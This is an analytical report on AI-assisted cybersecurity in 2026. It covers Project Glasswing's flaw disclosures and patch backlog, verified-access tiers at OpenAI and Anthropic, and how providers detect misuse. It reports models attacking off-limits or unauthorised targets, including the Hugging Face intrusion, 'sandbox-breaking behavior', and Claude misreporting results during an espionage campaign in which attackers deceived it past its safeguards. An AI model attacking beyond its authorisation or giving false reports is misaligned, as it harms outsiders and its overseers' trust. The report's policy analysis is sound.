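A flaw is useless to an attacker once everyone has repaired it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, the two sides searched at the same time. Suppose the defender searches first instead, finds five of ten flaws and repairs all five. An attacker who later gets the same model and finds the same five gains nothing. If the defender has repaired only one by then, the attacker can still use the other four. The value of a head start therefore depends on how many repairs defenders finish while it lasts.

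### Who got the model

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners. Seven are large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others are the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could search their own code and open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

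In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, provided that they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to RTTNews. In October, Anthropic moved existing members to the least restricted of three new access tiers.

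Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objects that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic justifies starting with large suppliers by arguing that repairs to their code protect everyone who relies on it. A hospital can benefit without using Mythos, as long as it installs the patches.

It is less clear how much attackers missed by not having Mythos Preview, but they probably missed more help with developing exploits than with finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about fifteen tests of hacking ability and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May acknowledges that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

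### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Once a model finds a suspected flaw, someone has to verify that it is real and report it privately to the people who maintain the software, a step known as disclosure. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws at these steps for the open-source software it has searched with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The counts leave out flaws that partners found in their own products.

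| Step | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discovery: Claude suspects a flaw | 37,966 |
| Verification: outside firms have checked it | 6,376 |
| Verification: outside firms have confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Disclosure: maintainers have received a report | 5,087 |
| Disclosure: maintainers have replied | 3,635 |
| Patch: maintainers have released a fix | 629 |
| Installation: users have installed the fix | no count |

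Six security firms reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report. In seven months they had checked 17% of the list. They confirmed 94.2% of what they checked, but this rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate may be lower for the rest of the list, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings.

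These firms had checked 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers, fewer than a third of the number of flaws they had confirmed. Some confirmed flaws needed no report because maintainers already knew of them, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

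While a flaw waits, someone else may find it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, Garrity's employer VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, had raised the worse possibility that attackers would find and exploit some of the waiting flaws first. Anthropic's public ledger shows unrevealed flaws only as hashes, codes that let it prove later what it knew without giving the details away, but the full descriptions must exist somewhere, and they are valuable to a thief.

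Patching is the slowest step measured so far. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. They released about three patches a day between those dates. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, although some of the reports will turn out to be mistaken or too minor to act on.

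VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's 629 covers every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The broader count was 421 when Garrity wrote in September, so it had risen by 208 in about two months. Repairs were slow but continued, although VulnCheck's count suggests they had nearly stopped.

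Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as flaws that other people found while Anthropic delayed. The duplicates are a problem because Anthropic had already reported many of them, so maintainers had to deal with the same bug more than once.

### Maintainers with too many reports

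In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle such reports were already overloaded.

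The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. By custom, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The 90 days had passed for all the May reports by late August. Even if all 629 patches released by November fixed flaws reported by May, they would cover only about two fifths of those reports. Some of the others have probably turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. The deadline also puts pressure on maintainers, because the finder may publish a flaw before they have had time to fix it.

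According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were low-severity flaws. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still undecided. This result does not contradict the 94.2% confirmation rate, because the reports seem to have come through a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October, which leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. The curl reports show how much work unchecked findings can create.

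According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October. This should save the maintainers some work, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way.

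Companies that repair their own code are faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic says these customers are faster in large part because they fix their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with outsiders.

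In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, so they will help with the shortage of people's time if Claude can take over enough of the checking and patching. Someone still has to review the results, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), which cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode.

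### 129,000 flaws found and two exploited

In October, Anthropic announced that its Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own searches of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

Anthropic based the count on a survey of only some of the partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is reasonable only if the other partners found flaws at a similar rate. They may have found fewer, since partners with a lot to report had more reason to answer. Each partner probably checked its own findings, which would make "verified" a weaker standard here than in the open-source count. Some of the verified flaws may also not have been fixed.

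By late September, Garrity at VulnCheck had a list of 300 flaws whose public records credited Anthropic or Glasswing. Attackers were known to have exploited two of them (0.67%), one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. By 9 November the list had grown to 442, but the number known to have been exploited was still two. Most of the first 300 flaws were serious, with 180 rated high or critical.

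The two totals differ so much because a flaw enters Garrity's list only if someone publishes a record of it and credits Anthropic. A partner such as Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw in its own product and patch it without doing either. Flaws still waiting for a patch are usually missing too. There is no reason to expect the 0.67% exploitation rate to apply to the partners' findings, which are a very different set of flaws. If it did, attackers would have exploited about 860 of them.

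Neither number measures what the head start achieved. So few of the 300 flaws may be known to have been exploited because they were of little use to attackers, because patches arrived in time, or because nobody noticed the attacks. The 0.67% figure could therefore occur even if the programme achieved nothing. The 129,000 includes an unknown number of flaws that attackers would never have found. A better test would be to give the unpatched code to a model that attackers can use and count how many of the repaired flaws it finds.

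### Attacks built from published patches

Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Attackers can then exploit the flaw on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Security specialists call a publicly known flaw of this kind an N-day. Turning a patch into an attack used to take experts weeks, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

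In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much AI shortens this time. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code on web pages. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows, even with its safeguards off.

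Even well-run update systems are slower than this. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mozilla's fixes were visible in Firefox's public source code for a median of 19 days before users received them.

A working exploit is only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and the Windows exploits were useful only to someone who already had access to the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce experts.

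Whether a patch makes users safer on average depends on how quickly they install it. Let p be the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw if nobody published a patch, q the chance that they build an attack from the patch, and s the share of users who have not installed it by then. The average risk is p without the patch and q × s with it, so the patch helps if

q × s < p

Suppose that p is 10% and q is 40%, roughly the success rate in the Windows test. If a tenth of users have not updated, the patch lowers the average risk from 10% to 4%, but raises the risk for those users from 10% to 40%. If more than a quarter have not updated, the average risk rises too. The added risk to users who have not updated shrinks as attackers get better at finding flaws themselves, because p then rises toward q.

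Some organisations cannot update their systems quickly. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or guarantees of uninterrupted service. More ordinary systems can be slow to update too. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that Moody's, the credit rating agency, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

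Glasswing gives such organisations more patches to install. By May, a release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Besides faster patching, Anthropic recommends protections that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs. Software makers can also release patches sooner, as Mozilla did when it moved Firefox's minor releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

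### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic estimated when it announced Mythos Preview that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned this estimate four weeks later, on 5 May, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to matching Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months.

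A rival's model ends the head start only if attackers can use it for attacks. OpenAI's public models had strict safeguards, and so did Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public in June, two months after Glasswing began. Attackers could not use Fable 5's full hacking ability unless they got past the safeguards.

Defenders who depend on a hosted model can also lose access to it, which interrupts their head start. On 12 June the White House issued a directive banning foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Defenders who have downloaded an open-weight model, by contrast, can keep using it.

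Open-weight models matter more for the length of the head start because their users can remove the safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared in October or November 2026. This date is rough because a combined score can hide a larger gap in exploit development, where Mythos Preview was strongest.

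Late October also brought a wave of announcements of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". One of the flaws was in the software development platform GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave as the moment when AI's security risks began to materialise. Defenders' searches also lead to announcements, so the wave does not show when the head start ended.

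By December, Mythos Preview had lost its lead among hosted models. In April, it had been the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a better-protected network in every completed run.

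If attackers did get a comparable open-weight model in October or November, defenders had about half a year. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but too short for many open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so an attacker with a comparable model is likely to find many of the unpatched ones.

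## Identity checks and access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June 2026, but far more people defend computer systems. A provider that wants to help them must distinguish them from attackers who send the same requests. Verified access relies on facts that the request does not contain: who the user is, what they are authorised to test and how well they protect their account.

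An identity check makes it harder for a criminal to apply under a false name, but it does not establish that a genuine security tester has the target company's permission. A criminal who steals an approved account avoids the application checks, so providers also set rules for logging in.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a filter blocked 1,980 requests from defenders and 95 of the 100 from attackers. Suppose 70% of the defenders' requests come from verified accounts, and the filter lets all of these through. It would then block only 594 requests from defenders. If one of the attackers' requests also came from a verified account, about six would get an answer instead of five. Verification can therefore prevent most of the wrongful blocks while adding little risk, provided attackers seldom get hold of verified accounts. The one extra request may be unusually dangerous, though, since an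 attacker who manages to get a verified account probably knows what to do with the answer.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved members of Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with looser filters that allowed more defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that patches worked. These filters still blocked requests to steal credentials, hide on a system or attack other people's machines. Some defenders of critical infrastructure could also try GPT-5.5-Cyber for red teaming and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

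OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had already published the flaw and a patch. A user asks for a proof of concept to check that the patch works. With default access, GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. With Trusted Access, it writes the proof of concept and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on. The user then asks to try it on a live server, using a command that only displays basic information about the machine. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers a way to check the server without attacking it. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for the live test and tries it on the practice server.

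The user's request doesn't show who owns the live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber helps because OpenAI has approved the account for such work, and OpenAI has to trust the user to choose a server they have permission to attack.

From June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used a phishing-resistant login method, which prevents a fake login page from capturing what a thief would need to log in.

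In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders faced high refusal rates. Daybreak Blue gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without its separate security filters, for work such as incident response and code review. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for advanced research on flaws and exploits.

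The tiers differ greatly in how often they answer offensive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. The difference was small because the model itself refused nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which researchers had criticised for refusing too often.

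OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, on 5 November. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it, and by default programs could connect to it only from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. It also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. The version of Astra released in September was for defensive uses only, and more advanced functions were to follow in stages through Daybreak (ITmedia NEWS, 2026, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*).

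A stolen Red account is now worth more than a stolen GPT-5.5-Cyber account was in May. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

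OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets the user has authorised. This was a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which models attacked the company without being told to. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment and placed easy but off-limits targets around it. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. The training protects outsiders from an honest tester's agent, but it does not help if the user lies about which targets are authorised.

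### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Glasswing scheme gave selected organisations access to Mythos models, while the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two into one programme with three tiers.

Verification matters a great deal for Anthropic's customers because its public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce mistaken blocks. However, the need for verification may be shrinking. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, and that Anthropic says this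 did not weaken its protection against misuse.

The current terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), cover Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the programme, in every tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
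| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now longer because of demand | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, they must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the codes that let a program use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, they must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys.

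Red Team Access requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants must also show that they do this work. A company's own red team, for example, must prove that it has an established security programme and give evidence of its testers' skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can look up a certificate in a public register, but it largely has to trust the applicant's statement that future tests will be approved.

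Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. An applicant has to explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

### The test on 50 attack tasks

Anthropic tested how the tiers treat 50 attack tasks from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, using Opus 5.5. The Hacker News reports these results:

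| Access to Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without verification | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | not reported |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

The safeguards clearly distinguish between the tiers. Defense Access gave little more help with these attacks than an ordinary account, so an impostor who got into that tier would still meet most of the filters. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none of the attacks. Opus 5.5 completed no more tasks without safeguards, so the 16 it failed in that tier were beyond its ability, at least on that attempt. OpenAI found the same pattern in its test of Daybreak, with 2.0% of advanced requests answered in the defensive tier and 95.0% in the offensive one.

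Anthropic said such results gave it confidence that it could make these abilities "safely available to a broader set of defenders". The results support only part of that claim, because the test measured what happens after Anthropic has put an account in a tier. It did not measure how often a criminal would get approval or how quickly Anthropic would notice a stolen account. Under Red Team Access, safety depends almost entirely on admissions and monitoring, because the filters stopped none of the attacks. Testers could check admissions by applying with false credentials, with Anthropic's permission, and counting how many applications its reviewers approve.

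The results also don't show how well Defense Access works for defenders, because all 50 tasks were attacks. Blocking 46 of them is a success only if the tier still allows incident response and malware analysis. The test can't show what Specialized Access adds, since Red Team Access already blocked nothing. With only 50 tasks, a tier that blocked none of them could still block up to about 6% of similar tasks.

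### Small organisations, volunteers and defenders abroad

Checks like these favour organisations that already have certificates, legal departments and security staff. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it is at least a year old and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. A consultant who works alone can apply as an individual only for Defense Access, which blocked nearly all the attack tasks in Anthropic's test. The rule excludes some capable and honest testers, and it is easier to defend as a precaution than as a judgement of skill, because Anthropic can check more records for an organisation than for a person.

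Volunteers who maintain open-source software qualify for Defense Access, but they need a paid Claude plan. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity to Anthropic. That may be a reasonable requirement for access to a powerful model, but some will refuse, and their software may be just as widely used as anyone else's.

Both providers also offer the results of a model's work without access to the model. Customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. It also offers free scans to open-source projects that cannot pay (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which companies such as Accenture,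 CrowdStrike and Cloudflare use the models on behalf of their customers without giving those customers access.

A hospital with no security team is probably better served by a supplier that operates the model and interprets the findings than by an account of its own. But the hospital still has to pay the supplier and install the fixes. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. The training and support may matter more to such organisations than the subsidised access.

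Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including its legal environment, the risk that someone diverts its access to other uses and the risk that an authority compels it to hand over access. A water company could therefore be turned down because of its government's powers, even if its staff are honest. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. Glasswing already had members outside the United States.

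The concern about compelled access is legitimate, since a government that can order a company to hand over its account can use it for attacks. But a company refused access for this reason still has to defend itself, and it can turn to an open-weight model. The provider then has no account to monitor, and the company gets a somewhat weaker tool.

### Approval during an attack

A company that applies for verified access after discovering an intruder may get it too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, while Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the July attack in hours. After approval, an administrator may also have to turn on access, and companies that use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

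Organisations can apply before an attack, and Anthropic makes this fairly easy for defensive work. An organisation that asks for a higher tier gets a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies. It can also hire a security firm that is already approved to work for clients, in which case it needs no account of its own. Neither option helps organisations that have never heard of the programme, which are often those with the fewest staff.

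Approved access can fail in other ways during an emergency. Red Team and Specialized Access cover only named teams, up to the user limit. If a company using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds that limit, for example by adding staff to deal with an attack, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back under the limit. Approved users may also still have requests refused. Verified access therefore reduces the need for a tested fallback model but does not remove it.

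### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Verified access gives intruders a reason to steal credentials. Ondrejka (2026) concedes this in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, which argues for wider access. A stolen Red Team account would be more useful to an intruder than an ordinary one, and stealing it would perhaps be easier than inventing a testing firm with a convincing history.

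Providers have responded with stricter login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, so a criminal who phishes a password cannot log in without the physical key. Restricting access to approved networks and using short-lived API keys limit what a thief can do with other stolen credentials. These measures are weaker against an intruder who controls a tester's computer after the tester has logged in, because the requests then come from the right device and network.

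Identity checks are even weaker against a dishonest employee, who has a valid login and a real job. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce this risk, but the provider still has to detect misuse, so Anthropic generally requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, which protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with less evidence of misuse.

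The damage from theft also depends on the number of accounts. If 1% of accounts were stolen each year, a tier with 100 users would have one stolen account a year, and a tier with 10,000 would have 100. This is a good reason to keep the offensive tiers small and admit more users to the defensive ones, as both companies do.

### Who decides who is a defender

OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules, judge the applications and can withdraw access. They also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to businesses. This could tempt it to approve large customers too readily. A company worried about bad publicity might instead be too strict with unfamiliar applicants.

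The providers rely partly on outside judgement. Anthropic accepts evidence from accreditation bodies, public registers of flaws and independent security audits, so much of the decision rests on standards that the security industry already uses. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the second application. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies. An independent appeal would be a modest improvement. The provider would keep control of its model and would only have to explain a refusal to someone outside the company.

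Handing the decision to a government would raise a different problem. The US government already takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, so a power company outside the US may need its approval. Ondrejka, chief technology officer of Onebrief, wants the government to go further for American agencies and remove the barriers that keep strong models from its own defenders. Onebrief makes planning software for military commands, and Ondrejka acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules.

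Ondrejka argues that attackers use whatever works, including stolen accounts and foreign software, while American defenders must go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audits. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president promised to give national security staff the most capable models "without delay". In July, the White House launched the Gold Eagle Initiative to coordinate government and industry work on software flaws, but Ondrejka says it has not solved the access problem. The memorandum also called for a range where the government could test AI systems for national security, if Congress funded it. Ondrejka wants the range to have named owners, firm deadlines and real power to buy systems.

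The argument is strong when an agency has to investigate an intrusion and cannot use a suitable model. But its main example, Hugging Face, is a private company whose trouble came from providers' filters, not government procurement, so faster purchasing would not have helped it. Agencies are delayed by audits, which looser filters would not shorten.

Military and intelligence agencies also attack other countries' systems, so a provider that confirms an applicant works for one still doesn't know whether the applicant will use an exploit to repair a system or break into one. Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on its models' abilities or use them for another purpose. But it lets government red teams apply for Red Team Access if they name the team and its leader, show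 evidence of the team's skill and confirm that each test is approved in advance. An agency that tests its own networks should be able to meet those terms.

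## Attackers on hosted models and what the provider can see

Identity checks let some attackers through, and most attackers never apply for verified access, so providers also monitor how people use their models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

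### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after deceiving the model about the purpose of the work. Most of its other tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing.

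The operators chose the targets. Claude explored each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

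The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. They used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, so the attackers and the investigators were both using the same company's model. The investigators also had records, unavailable to the victims, of what the attackers had asked Claude to do.

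Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so other companies could not search their own logs for the group or test the attribution. The announcement also said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic also sells Claude as a tool for defence, a use its own report recommends.

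The 80% to 90% figure is especially hard to check. Anthropic inferred it from the number and pace of requests, but could not see what the operators did away from Claude, such as building the software that directed the attack. The figure also depends on how the work is measured. By working time, Claude's share in the example above would be more than 95%. These problems cast more doubt on whether the attack was largely autonomous than on whether it happened. Whether Claude did 60% of the work or 90% makes little difference to whether a provider can catch attackers.

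### What the provider's records reveal

An attacker who uses a hosted model gives the provider information that would otherwise stay on the attacker's own machines. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. Each victim could see at most the attack on itself, but Anthropic could see all the attacks, link the accounts involved and work out whom to warn.

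Attackers can also give themselves away by asking for technical help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the address of the server the group used to control its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

Such records are of limited use if the provider reads them too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can protect the next victim but comes too late to help that one. Filters that block requests immediately are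 fast enough, but they also cause the mistaken refusals that defenders complain about.

Stolen API keys make attackers harder to identify, because their requests appear to come from a paying customer. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Cancelling a stolen key does little harm to the attacker and interrupts the customer's work. But it also gives the provider a reason to tell the customer about the theft, which may be the first sign of a larger break-in.

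### Malware that needs a hosted model to run

Some malware calls a hosted model while it runs, so the model's provider can disable part of it. Google's researchers discovered an example called PROMPTFLUX in June 2025. One version was designed to prompt Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. The code contained the malware's Gemini API key. If Google revokes that key, existing copies can still run, but they can no longer use Gemini to rewrite their code.

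PROMPTFLUX's dependence on Gemini also made it easier to find. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's team discovered the malware by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini. Google says it disabled the assets associated with the malware. PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, so the case demonstrates the detection method but does not show that it stopped a real attack.

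PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, depended more heavily on a model. It queried the model for the commands it needed to collect documents and system information from the victim's computer, and would have had nothing to run without a response. It reached the model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could revoke the tokens, but the group could then download the model, run it on its own server and direct new copies of the malware there.

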